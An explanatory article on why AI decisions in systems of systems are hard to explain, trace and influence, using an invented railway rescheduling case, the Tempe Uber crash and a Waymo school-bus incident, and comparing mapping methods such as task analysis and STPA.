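# Explaining, Tracing and Influencing AI Decisions in Systems of Systems

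## What is a system of systems, and what does it mean to explain or trace a decision in one?

A system of systems is a set of systems that work together to do something none of them does alone, though each is useful by itself and separately managed. Engineers call each member a constituent system. The internet is the usual example. Its networks have different owners and exchange data under shared protocols, and no single owner runs the whole. Other examples are air traffic management, disaster response, and a railway where one company maintains the track and others run the trains.

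Many constituent systems now contain an AI component, a part whose outputs come from a learned model or an AI planner. One organisation's model may classify a sensor reading, another's planner may act on the classification, and the effects may reach the staff of a third. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system during its work and answers for the result. When an outcome looks wrong, the operator will want to know why the AI did what it did, and somebody else, often an investigator, will want to reconstruct how the outcome came about. A system can meet one of these needs without meeting the other. Both are harder to meet when the causes and effects of a decision lie partly in systems that other people own.

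### Maier's two tests

The standard definition of a system of systems comes from the American systems engineer Mark Maier. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, Maier (1998) began by noting that the phrase, taken literally, covers a personal computer, since the disk drive, monitor and processor are all systems too. Formally, Maier wrote, the term "has no distinguishing power".

Maier proposed two conditions that a system of systems must meet. Operational independence means that each constituent system could still do useful work for its own customers if the whole were taken apart. Managerial independence means that the constituents actually do run independently. Separate organisations acquire them, and each continues to operate in its own right while it belongs to the whole.

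An air-defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres is a system of systems if those elements can and do operate on their own. A single missile is not one, however sophisticated, because its motor, body and sensor do not operate separately. The network would not be one either if a single authority bought and ran all of it and removed the redundancy that lets the parts work alone.

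The International Space Station shows what happens when only one condition holds. Maier wrote in 1998 that management of the project was divided, because national space agencies were developing the components largely independently. But most of the components could do little or nothing without the others. One Russian component was needed to keep the whole assembly in orbit, and the overall development organisation had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on schedule, or at all. Maier thought this mismatch was one source of the station's problems.

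A single complicated machine may well have more parts than a system of systems, but one authority decides what those parts are for and when they change. In a system of systems, an owner can update or withdraw a constituent for reasons that have nothing to do with the whole. The designers of the whole can mostly control only the interfaces, the agreed formats and protocols through which the constituents exchange information. Maier went so far as to say that there is nothing else to architect. The arrangement also costs more than a purpose-built machine for the same job, because systems that can work alone duplicate some of each other's abilities.

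Textbooks often give five characteristics instead of two. Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*, spell them out and credit them to Maier. The list adds three items to the two kinds of independence:

- geographic distribution, which often means that the constituents can readily exchange information but not much mass or energy
- evolutionary development, in that the whole is never finished and its owners keep adding, removing and modifying functions
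- emergent behaviour, in that the whole does things that no constituent does.

Sage and Cuppan call something a system of systems when it has all or most of the five characteristics. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in SEBoK, the systems engineering profession's online reference work, calls the five "characteristics (not criteria)" and treats only the two kinds of independence as decisive. This is closer to Maier's 1998 paper, which rejected geography as a test. Systems on one ship can form a system of systems if they are commanded independently, but equipment under a single command does not become one by being spread over hundreds of square miles.

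A pipeline company might own every sensor and valve along a thousand miles of pipe, extend the network each year, and see behaviour in the whole network that no single valve has. The pipeline is a system of systems under Sage and Cuppan's majority rule, but a single large system under Maier's. Maier's rule seems better for questions about explaining and tracing decisions, because the company owns every part and can open any log it likes.

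Writers use the term "emergent behaviour" loosely. Here it means behaviour of the whole that comes from interactions and cannot be located in any one constituent system. Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, attributes nearly the same wording to a 1996 paper by Maier, along with the view that a system of systems serves its principal purposes through such behaviour. Emergence is therefore not in itself a fault, though SEBoK warns of unintended interactions that threaten safety. The coordinated movement of a flock of starlings may be emergent, whereas a system's weight is not, because it is only the sum of the weights of its parts.

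In much of the literature, emergent behaviour must also be surprising. Axelsson finds this problematic because surprise depends on what the observer already knows, and it wears off once someone has seen the behaviour and described it to others. Axelsson prefers a scale that runs from effects an engineer can work out from the static arrangement of the parts, through effects that only a simulation will reveal, to effects, if any exist, that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle. An engineer short of time may have to treat all of these effects as if they were impossible to deduce from the parts.

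Systems of systems also differ in how much central control they have. SEBoK distinguishes four types:

| Type | Who sets the purpose | What holds the constituents together |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central management | Constituents can run alone but normally serve the central purpose |
| Acknowledged | A designated manager with resources for the whole | Cooperative agreements; owners keep their own funding and objectives |
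| Collaborative | The participants, by agreement | More or less voluntary cooperation |
| Virtual | Nobody | Relatively invisible mechanisms, as in a national economy |

Real systems of systems usually mix these types and shift between them over time. Maier, who named all of the types except the acknowledged one, thought that misclassifying a system causes practical harm. People who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one think they have more control than they do, and they count on separate organisations to cooperate when those organisations will not reliably do so.

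### A real kind of system, or a way of looking at one?

Not everyone accepts that systems of systems are a distinct kind of system. In *On the Nature of Systems of Systems*, a talk to the International Council on Systems Engineering, Brook (2016) argued that it depends on the viewpoint. The whole is just a system to someone watching how it behaves in its surroundings once it is running steadily, but a system of systems to someone looking at how people develop the parts and fit them together. On the second view, every system is a system of systems during its development. Brook suggested making coupling between systems the defining feature and treating independence as secondary, but presented all these ideas as speculative. Brook also reported, from private correspondence, that Maier regretted having used the term and by then preferred "systems that agglomerate for a purpose". Maier had already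 called the term infelicitous in the 1998 paper and offered "collaborative systems" as a better name.

*Systems-of-Systems* (Agua, Correia and Gonçalves, 2026) argues that systems of systems are "socio-technical constructs" rather than things that engineers design. Participants hold them together by agreement for as long as the agreement suits them. On this view, a frigate or an aircraft carrier is merely complicated, even if defence writers call it a system of systems, because a central authority designed it. One of the paper's arguments is that even ten elements have far too many possible configurations for anyone to establish causes and effects in the way that engineering design requires. Ten elements have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible links, and if each link can be on or off, there are 2⁴⁵ configurations, or about 35 trillion.

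The same arithmetic would rule out designing a circuit board, since ten chips also have 45 possible links. Engineers design circuit boards every day because they get to decide which links exist. The argument about authority is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on numbers in the trillions. If no one can order the owners to keep a link as it is, a design for the whole system is at best a proposal.

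At least for explaining decisions, it seems reasonable to accept Brook's point that the boundary of a system of systems is a choice, and that different people will draw it differently, while treating control over the software inside it as a matter of fact. Ownership and contracts determine who may change a piece of software without asking anyone, whether or not anybody has drawn a diagram. SEBoK notes that many systems of systems go unrecognised until they become significant for some reason, which suggests that they exist independently of the analyst's viewpoint.

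### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Explainability is a system's ability to give a person the reasons for an output in a form that person can use. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which inputs, components, versions and people led to an outcome. A complete log of every message and calculation provides excellent traceability, but it doesn't provide explainability if nobody can interpret it.

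Early AI research ran into a milder version of this problem. The explanations given by MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, were essentially traces of the rules it had applied. According to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, such rule structures improved people's trust and their insight into the system's reasoning, but were still unsatisfactory because they rested on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. The committee borrows the word "soliloquies" for the extreme case, in which a system sets out its whole chain of reasoning at greater length than the listener wants, or in terms the listener cannot follow.

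Explainability can also exist without traceability. Suppose a triage tool displays a message to a nurse that it ranked a patient as urgent because of low blood pressure, and saves no record. The nurse has a usable reason, but a month later nobody can establish which reading the tool used or which version of the software was running.

Decision provenance is recorded information about the chain of data, components and actors that led to a decision and followed from it. A decision trace is the set of these records for one decision, linked from its first inputs to its effects. Replay means running a recorded decision again with one input or component changed, to see whether the outcome changes.

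The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency, which is real-time information about what an AI system is doing, from explainability, which provides reasons afterward for what it did. The committee describes explainability as backward-looking, in the sense that it looks back over the AI's reasoning. A person can still read an explanation of a recommendation before deciding whether to accept it, if there is time. The committee thinks there often won't be time in fast-moving operations, so it expects people to rely mainly on the live display and explanations to mostly improve their understanding for the next occasion.

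A warehouse screen that shows every robot's position, route and next stop has display transparency. It lacks explainability if it doesn't show why a robot is taking its route, and it lacks traceability if no record of the display remains after the shift.

Operator influence is the ability to make an informed choice in time to change what an AI system does, before or during its operation. A supervisor who watches a live map of driverless trains but cannot redirect them has display transparency without influence. A protection system that disconnects a power line within milliseconds and logs every step provides traceability, so engineers can reconstruct the event afterwards, but nobody could have intervened. A drone supervisor who receives a clear account of the aircraft's choices after it has landed has an explanation but no influence over that flight.

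Pressing a stop button with no idea what the machine is about to do is not informed influence, because it is little more than a guess. The information need not come from the AI, though. A warehouse supervisor who knows that a loading bay's floor is wet can send a robot elsewhere without learning why it chose that bay. Designing controls that people can use to exert informed influence is a task for human factors, the discipline that fits systems to the abilities and limits of the people who work with them.

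### An invented case on the railway

The running example is an invented incident on a rail network, but its division of labour is realistic enough. Tomlinson's *A systems approach to reducing train accident risk* is a case study of Network Rail, the British infrastructure manager. It says that the safety of the whole railway depends on the infrastructure manager, the train operators and the station operators, each of whom has to understand and control risk.

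In the invented case, a supplier's detector monitors points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. It estimates a 0.62 probability that one set of points has a fault. This estimate goes to a gateway, software that belongs to the infrastructure manager and passes the track's condition on to other systems. The gateway reports points as "unavailable" when the probability is 0.60 or more, so it reports these as unavailable.

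An AI rescheduler, which revises the timetable when part of the network is out of use, holds a train for nine minutes. The train company's own crew system, which assigns drivers, then reassigns the held train's driver, and this delays a second train.

A traffic controller supervises the rescheduler and has 40 seconds to object. A track crew has told the controller by phone that the points work.

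## Why is an AI decision harder to explain inside a system of systems?

In the railway example, the traffic controller has 40 seconds to object to the nine-minute hold. Suppose the rescheduler has a good explanation tool, which displays this reason: the points were unavailable, and the train would have run on time if they had been available. This accurately explains the rescheduler's decision, but it is little help to a controller who has just heard by phone that the points work.

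The underlying reason is that a detector put the probability of a fault at only 0.62, which exceeded the threshold of 0.60 that somebody at the infrastructure manager had once chosen. Most explanation methods would miss this because they deal with one component at a time. A method might rank the rescheduler's inputs by their influence on the output, or find the smallest change in the inputs that would have released the train. In both cases it takes the inputs as given, so it doesn't explain why one of them was "unavailable". Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, accepts that such methods are necessary but argues they are not sufficient for a system with several components.

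The narrow scope of explanation methods is one of seven overlapping mechanisms that make these decisions hard to explain. The accidents described below involve several of them at once.

### Information that never reaches the person asking

The gateway turned 0.62 into a single word. It would have sent the same word for 0.99 and the opposite word for 0.59. Interfaces between systems often discard information like this, usually because the receiving system has no use for it, but in this case the controller does.

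Suppose a track crew is nine times as likely to report working points when the points work as when they are faulty. If the probability of a fault is 0.62 before the crew phones, the odds of a fault are 0.62 to 0.38, or about 1.6 to 1. A phone report that the points work divides those odds by nine, which leaves a probability of about 15%. If the initial probability is 0.99, the same report leaves a probability of about 92%. The controller's screen looks the same in both cases, even though the controller has good reason to question the hold in the first and hardly any in the second.

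Some information is recorded but remains out of reach. The figure of 0.62 may well be in the gateway's input log, and the sensor readings behind it may be on the supplier's servers, but the controller can access neither. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) observe that people usually lose track of data once it crosses a technical boundary between pieces of software or an administrative boundary between organisations or jurisdictions. It then becomes hard to work out what went wrong, who was responsible, and sometimes even which organisations took part. They propose decision provenance as a remedy.

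The detector's supplier, in turn, never learns that an uncertain estimate delayed two trains, so it has no reason to reconsider how it reports uncertainty. An engineer can often make one system share more information with another by adding a field to a message, but sharing it between organisations takes a contract, and the supplier may regard its readings as a trade secret.

### Decisions that no single component made

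An ordinary test of whether something caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have been different without it. By this test, the delay in the railway example had at least four causes, and no single component made the whole decision. The train would have left on time if the detector's estimate had been 0.59, if the gateway's threshold had been 0.65, if the rescheduler's settings had required confirmation of the fault, or if the controller had objected in time.

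Winikoff gives the example of a driverless car with an obstacle ahead. The sensing component detects the obstacle, rules out stopping because another car is close behind, and passes the problem to a rule-based component. That component rejects a lane change and passes the problem to a planner, which selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option left. A log that named the planner as the source of the decision would be accurate, but it would omit the two earlier steps that left the planner with only bad options.

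It is also hard to explain why something did *not* happen. Winikoff draws on social science research showing that people tend to want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The controller might ask why the rescheduler didn't send the train by a parallel line. The rescheduler may have considered that line and rejected it, the gateway may never have listed it as open, or the crew system may have had no driver qualified to use it. Someone has to know which component could have produced the alternative before they can direct the question to it, and a record of what did happen may not mention an option that never came up. Winikoff concludes that either the records must include possible alternatives, or an explanation tool must be able to explore with the component what could have happened instead.

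This kind of question is common in practice. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners. One of them, who leads development of crew-planning software for airlines, said that some 10,000 crew members look at the finished plans and wonder why they didn't get a different assignment. These crew members know which planning system to ask about, but people affected by a decision in a system of systems may not.

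### Loops, and systems that change overnight

So far the effects in the railway example have run in one direction, from the detector to the second train. Now suppose the crew system sends its new roster back to the rescheduler. The held train has lost its driver, so the rescheduler extends the hold. Because of the longer hold, the crew system assigns the replacement driver to another service, and the rescheduler extends the hold again. The rescheduler's explanation for the hold is that the train has no driver, and the crew system's explanation for reassigning the driver is that the train is on hold. Both explanations are correct, but neither includes the loop that keeps the train in the station.

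*Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020) uses the term "livelock" for a pattern in which systems keep changing in reaction to one another and never settle into a compatible state. The review, written for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, includes a 2019 disruption at London's Victoria and London Bridge stations, when backup systems did not engage. Because the power supply had not failed outright, the signals that reached the backup systems were too weak to start them. No component failed or departed from its design, so an investigator who checked each one for a fault would have found nothing wrong.

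People can be part of such loops too. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, argue that studying the contributions of people and machines separately may miss properties of the whole. Their paper discusses military teams conceptually and reports no measurements, so the infrastructure cases are better evidence.

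Owners also update their systems separately. If the detector's supplier retrains its model overnight, the readings that produced 0.62 on Monday might produce 0.57 on Tuesday, and the gateway would then report the same points as available. The controller's understanding of why trains get held would be out of date, even if nobody at the control centre had changed anything.

Something similar happened on the British railway on 9 August 2019, though with conventional protection software instead of AI. Several generators disconnected from the grid, and the frequency of the power supply fell from 50 hertz to a low of 48.8. Twenty-nine trains of two classes shut down within 200 milliseconds of the frequency reaching 49 hertz, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). Drivers restarted seven of them with a battery reset, but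 the other 22 needed a technician with a laptop.

That afternoon, a battery reset could restart some trains but not others of the same class, because they were running different versions of the software. Siemens, the manufacturer, was partway through installing a new version across the fleet. The old version let a driver clear any shutdown with a battery reset without knowing its cause, and Siemens worried that drivers would restore power to a dangerous fault. The new version therefore required a technician for certain conditions, including low frequency.

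Each of these trains behaved as its software specified. But a dip in frequency reaches all of them at once, which a fault inside a train rarely does. The regulator concluded that the collective response followed from the design but "was not an explicit intention". To establish this, it had to deal with Network Rail, which owns the track, with the company that ran the trains, and with Siemens. The inquiries were also split along organisational lines. UKERC's *What happened on August 9th*, a summary by an energy research centre, describes a separate investigation that covered hospitals, an airport and a water treatment works.

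AI decisions about long-lived products may need explaining years after they are made. *Towards Continuous Explainability of Complex AI Systems* (2025) looks at car makers that use chains of AI methods to check thousands of linked design requirements. The cars last much longer than the AI tools, so an engineer may have to justify a design choice after the software that shaped it is no longer available. The paper sets out requirements for explanations that cover the whole chain and remain valid over time, but it does not test a system that meets them.

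### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The sequence of events below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

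| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
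| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the steering wheel |

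The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Whenever the object's label changed, the software that predicted movement ignored its earlier positions and started again. The sensors tracked the woman until the impact, but after each change the software treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the lane. The design also did not allow for pedestrians who intended to cross away from a crosswalk. Someone with an explanation tool would probably start with the classifier, because the changing labels stand out most in the table. The tool might show that the bicycle's wheels pulled the label one way and the walking figure another. That would help the people who train the classifier, but "bicycle" was not far wrong, and the explanation would not show how the label changes affected the prediction.

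Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But that version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so we can't tell from the simulation how much the retained history contributed.

An explanation of the classifier would also have omitted how the software controlled the brakes. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so when an emergency called for very hard braking, the software waited one second for the hazard to clear or for the operator to act, without alerting the operator at the start of that second. If the permitted braking still could not prevent a collision after the wait, the software would sound an alarm and slow the vehicle gradually, rather than brake hard just to make the impact less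 severe.

These settings also interacted. If the software had braked as hard as its limits allowed from the moment it registered the emergency, the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. That is not much of an improvement, because another setting limited how quickly braking could build up. Without that limit as well, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph.

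The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a separate test on a closed course also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy pedestrian or slow down significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

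The car's failure to brake could have come from Uber's software, Volvo's system or the operator. The crash records contained no data on Volvo's system, because the module that logs its activity records nothing when the system is off. Volvo therefore had to resort to simulation.

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and that the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing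 its operators. Even a good explanation of the classifier would not have revealed any of this.

Tempe was also a fairly easy case. By Maier's tests, the vehicle was closer to a single system than to a system of systems, because Uber could switch off Volvo's braking at will. Uber also gave investigators comprehensive data, which they can't count on getting when the records belong to several independent owners.

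### A school bus in Austin

A more recent NTSB investigation concerns Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

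The school district owns the bus and Waymo owns the car, and little connects them apart from lights, stop arms and traffic law, so they form a system of systems only in the loosest sense. Even so, explaining the driving software isn't enough to explain the decision. A correct explanation of the software would be that a human assistant had ruled out an active school bus. That doesn't explain why the assistant said no, what the assistant could see, or why a car that had already stopped needed an answer. As with the railway gateway, a complicated scene was reduced to one word as it passed between two parties, and neither party alone decided to pass the bus.

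Until recently, few outsiders would have known to ask about a driverless vehicle's remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven driverless-vehicle companies in 2026 and reported that the public had been largely unaware of the companies' reliance on remote workers.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem with a software update, which it completed on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident, and it maintained that the update had "meaningfully improved" its cars' behaviour, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). By late January, Waymo had received at least four further violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according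 to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The review will assess whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the regulator's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

More cars on the road or more careful reporting would also raise the count, and the regulator has not found that the update failed. Still, if the January error was partly due to the assistant or the wording of the question, improving the car's recognition of school buses would not have been enough to prevent it.

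### When taking a system apart does help

Many engineers would object that people understand a system by dividing it into parts. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies, whose customers imagine an operator pressing a button and sending the vehicle off on a mission. The consultant breaks this vision down into something like "250 constituent parts" and takes each of them seriously before combining them. Proposals to build AI itself from small units that people can understand rest on similar thinking. The NTSB worked in much the same way at Tempe, where it examined the sensors, the prediction of movement, the brakes and the operator separately before putting the sequence together.

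Carhart and colleagues take two conditions for this method from the systems theorist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. The interactions between the parts must be absent or weak enough to neglect, and the parts must behave linearly, so that their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole. The railway example meets neither condition. Raising the detector's estimate from 0.50 to 0.59 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.60 holds one train for nine minutes and delays another.

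Taken literally, though, these conditions seem too strict. Engineers explain circuits part by part even though transistors are nonlinear and interact strongly. They can do so because they know what passes between the components, and because the components stay the same once they are in place. More realistic conditions would be that the known interfaces cover everything that affects the outcome, and that each part behaves in the whole as it did when studied alone. If parts do change, someone must be able to retest the combination.

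The underwater vehicles show why retesting matters. The consultant recalled that engineers once extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not the autonomy. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns reliability more than explanation. But an explanation of how 250 parts work together may also be wrong as soon as someone changes a part, because it describes the combination that the team studied. One team could have insisted on retesting the vehicle, whereas on the railway the detector's supplier, the infrastructure manager and the train company would all have to agree to a retest.

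## How can operators map what the AI does in the whole system?

A map of the AI's role is a diagram or table that records what the systems pass to one another. Without this information, nobody can retest a combination of systems or even work out which company to ask about it. For each AI component, the map should show the operator what the component receives and from whom, what it decides, who or what acts on its output, who can stop it, and how long they have to do so.

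Who can stop an AI system may change during an operation. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes an invented scenario in which a soldier steers an armed drone by its video feed, and the drone can complete its attack alone if the radio link fails. The soldier can abort the attack while the link holds, but nobody can once it fails, so a map with a single entry for "who can stop it" would be wrong for part of that flight.

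Human-factors specialists and safety engineers have several methods for filling in such a map. These methods have different starting points, so they tend to leave out different things.

### Starting from the operator's task

Hierarchical task analysis starts from a person's goal. The analyst splits the goal into subgoals and the subgoals into tasks, stopping when more detail would make no practical difference. At each level, the analyst also writes a plan that gives the order of the tasks and the conditions for doing each one. In *Studying expert behaviour in sociotechnical systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues call it arguably the most popular task analysis method of all time and illustrate it with railway level crossings. Designers also use task analysis to divide work between people and AI, but for a map its main use is to show what the operator needs to know and when.

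In the railway example, the traffic controller's goal is to decide whether the nine-minute hold should stand. The tasks might be as follows, with invented but plausible times:

- notice the proposed hold (5 seconds)
- read the reason for it (5 seconds)
- phone someone to check whether the points work (45 seconds)
- judge how releasing the train would affect other trains (15 seconds)
- object, or let the hold stand (5 seconds).

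The tasks take 75 seconds in total, or 30 without the phone call, and the controller has 40 seconds. The controller can therefore make an informed objection only if the track crew's report arrives before the hold or very soon after it. Controllers could not follow a rule that required them to confirm every fault before accepting a hold.

The method is weak for this purpose because it shows other systems only where the controller deals with them. The gateway that turned a probability of 0.62 into "unavailable" would not appear, because none of the controller's tasks involves it.

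### Following each link between people and machines

Interaction failure analysis starts from the links instead. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out five steps:

1. Draw the activities of people and machines in parallel lanes, joined by arrows.
2. Mark each arrow that crosses between a person and a machine.
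3. Apply a general list of failure modes, or ways to go wrong, to each marked arrow.
4. Rewrite the relevant failure modes in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each one upstream to its possible causes and downstream to its effects.

The general list comes from sets of questions that Larwood and colleagues call lenses. One lens covers whether people use the output as the designer intended. Another covers the machine's behaviour, including how accurate the output is, whether the errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always produces the same output, and how much a slight change in the input changes the output. It also covers how the machine handles uncertainty and how well it performs near the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

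The worked example is an invented airport where an AI recommends how to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. In one failure mode, the air traffic controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. Downstream, the controller may start to ignore the AI, or may follow it without understanding it. Upstream, the cause may be unusual data, or a recommendation that keeps changing because of small changes in the input. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a high workload missed an opportunity to land it earlier.

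Larwood and colleagues illustrate instability with a light that turns green when a measurement rises above 50% and red otherwise. The railway gateway works in much the same way, so successive estimates of 0.59, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.61 would change the status of the points three times. One remedy is hysteresis, using different thresholds for switching on and off. If the gateway reported points as unavailable at 0.60 and as available again only below 0.50, the same four estimates would produce one change. This would steady the timetable, but the controller would know even less, because "unavailable" could now mean any probability from 0.50 upwards, depending on earlier estimates.

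Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for the tracing step because they think it depends on the system. The lack of a procedure matters more in a system of systems than in their airport example, which involves one controller and one AI. An analyst who traces "unavailable" upstream soon needs the gateway's settings and then the supplier's sensor readings, and may have no right to see either.

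### Looking for missing control and feedback

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of keeping a system under control, not just of preventing parts from failing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. In the first, the analyst decides which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. A loss can be anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as an injury or a delay. In the second, the analyst draws a control structure, in which each controller sits above whatever it controls, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

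In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it, because somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. The railway has examples of all four:

- the traffic controller does not object to a hold, although the points work
- the traffic controller objects to a hold, although the points are faulty
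- the traffic controller objects after the 40 seconds have run out
- the rescheduler keeps a hold in place after the points have returned to service.

The final step is to work out why each of these might happen. Often the cause is a mismatch between the real situation and the controller's model of it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a spacecraft lander that can crash without any part breaking. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, which produces a touchdown signal, so the software registers the craft as on the ground and shuts off the thrusters while it is still in the air.

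*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists three kinds of problems for human operators: missing, delayed or unclear feedback; a wrong mental model of how the system behaves; and errors in outside information such as procedures or spoken instructions. The word "unavailable" gives the traffic controller unclear feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that timing errors may be especially hard to prevent when software acts much faster than people.

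Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the control structure can make some flaws obvious. One controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose a safe command, while someone else receives that feedback but can't act on it. Two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same component, which was one of the concerns about the brakes at Tempe.

Some of the handbook's advice doesn't suit systems of systems very well. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. An analyst at the railway's control centre who followed this advice would leave out the supplier's detector, where the hold originated. It seems better to include other owners' systems, even if the analyst knows only their inputs and outputs, and to note who can change them.

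Standard STPA can also miss hazards that arise while developers are building a model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the control structure to cover development and identifies hazards that the standard method missed. The extended analysis is more complex and takes longer. On the railway, releasing a retrained detector would become a control action, and the analyst would have to consider what happens if the supplier releases it without telling the infrastructure manager.

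### When the tasks keep changing

Fixed task lists work best when people do a job in roughly the same way each time, but controllers may have to improvise during a flood or a major power failure. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) argues that standard models of how people work with automation assume one person, one machine and a narrowly defined task. But field studies in healthcare, emergency management and the military have found people stepping in and out of each other's roles as the situation changes. If the map names one person who can stop the AI, that person may be doing something else when it needs to be stopped.

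The paper proposes cognitive work analysis as an alternative. The analyst describes the purposes and limits that apply whatever steps people choose, rather than listing the steps. The analyst typically starts with the system's purpose, then lists the functions that serve it and the people and equipment that could carry out each one. Later stages cover the strategies people might use, how they could share the work, and the skills they would need.

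One function on the railway is to establish whether the points work. The detector and the track crew can both do this, and perhaps a driver who has just crossed the points can too. But the rescheduler uses only the detector's output, which it receives through the gateway. A task analysis would list the phone call as one of the controller's tasks, but it wouldn't show that the crew and the detector are two sources for the same fact.

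In *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues compared analyses of the same military helicopter mission-planning software. The two methods' outputs were entirely different but complementary, and the paper recommends using both. But cognitive work analysis is hard to learn and to do well. A control centre short of analysts might reasonably start with hierarchical task analysis of routine tasks and keep cognitive work analysis for serious disruption.

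### The railway map

The findings fit into a single table with one row for each link:

| Link | Sender's owner | Data passed | Information lost | Failure mode | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector to gateway | Supplier | Fault probability of 0.62 | Sensor readings, model version | Retraining shifts the estimate | Supplier's engineers, but not within 40 seconds |
| Gateway to rescheduler | Infrastructure manager | "Unavailable" | The probability and the 0.60 threshold | A small change in the estimate reverses the report | Whoever may change the threshold; no name on record |
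| Rescheduler to traffic controller | Control centre | Nine-minute hold and its reason | That the fault is only an estimate | Controller cannot judge the reason in time | Traffic controller, within 40 seconds |
| Rescheduler to crew system | Control centre | Length of the hold | The chance that the hold will end early | Driver moves to another train, then the hold ends | Train company's crew staff |
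| Crew system to rescheduler | Train company | New roster | Why the driver moved | Roster and hold prolong each other | Crew staff and traffic controller, if they talk |
| Track crew to traffic controller | Infrastructure manager | Phone report that the points work | Details that nobody writes down | Report goes no further | Traffic controller, by objecting |
| Traffic controller to gateway | Control centre | Nothing, as no link exists | The track crew's report | Gateway keeps reporting "unavailable" | Nobody |

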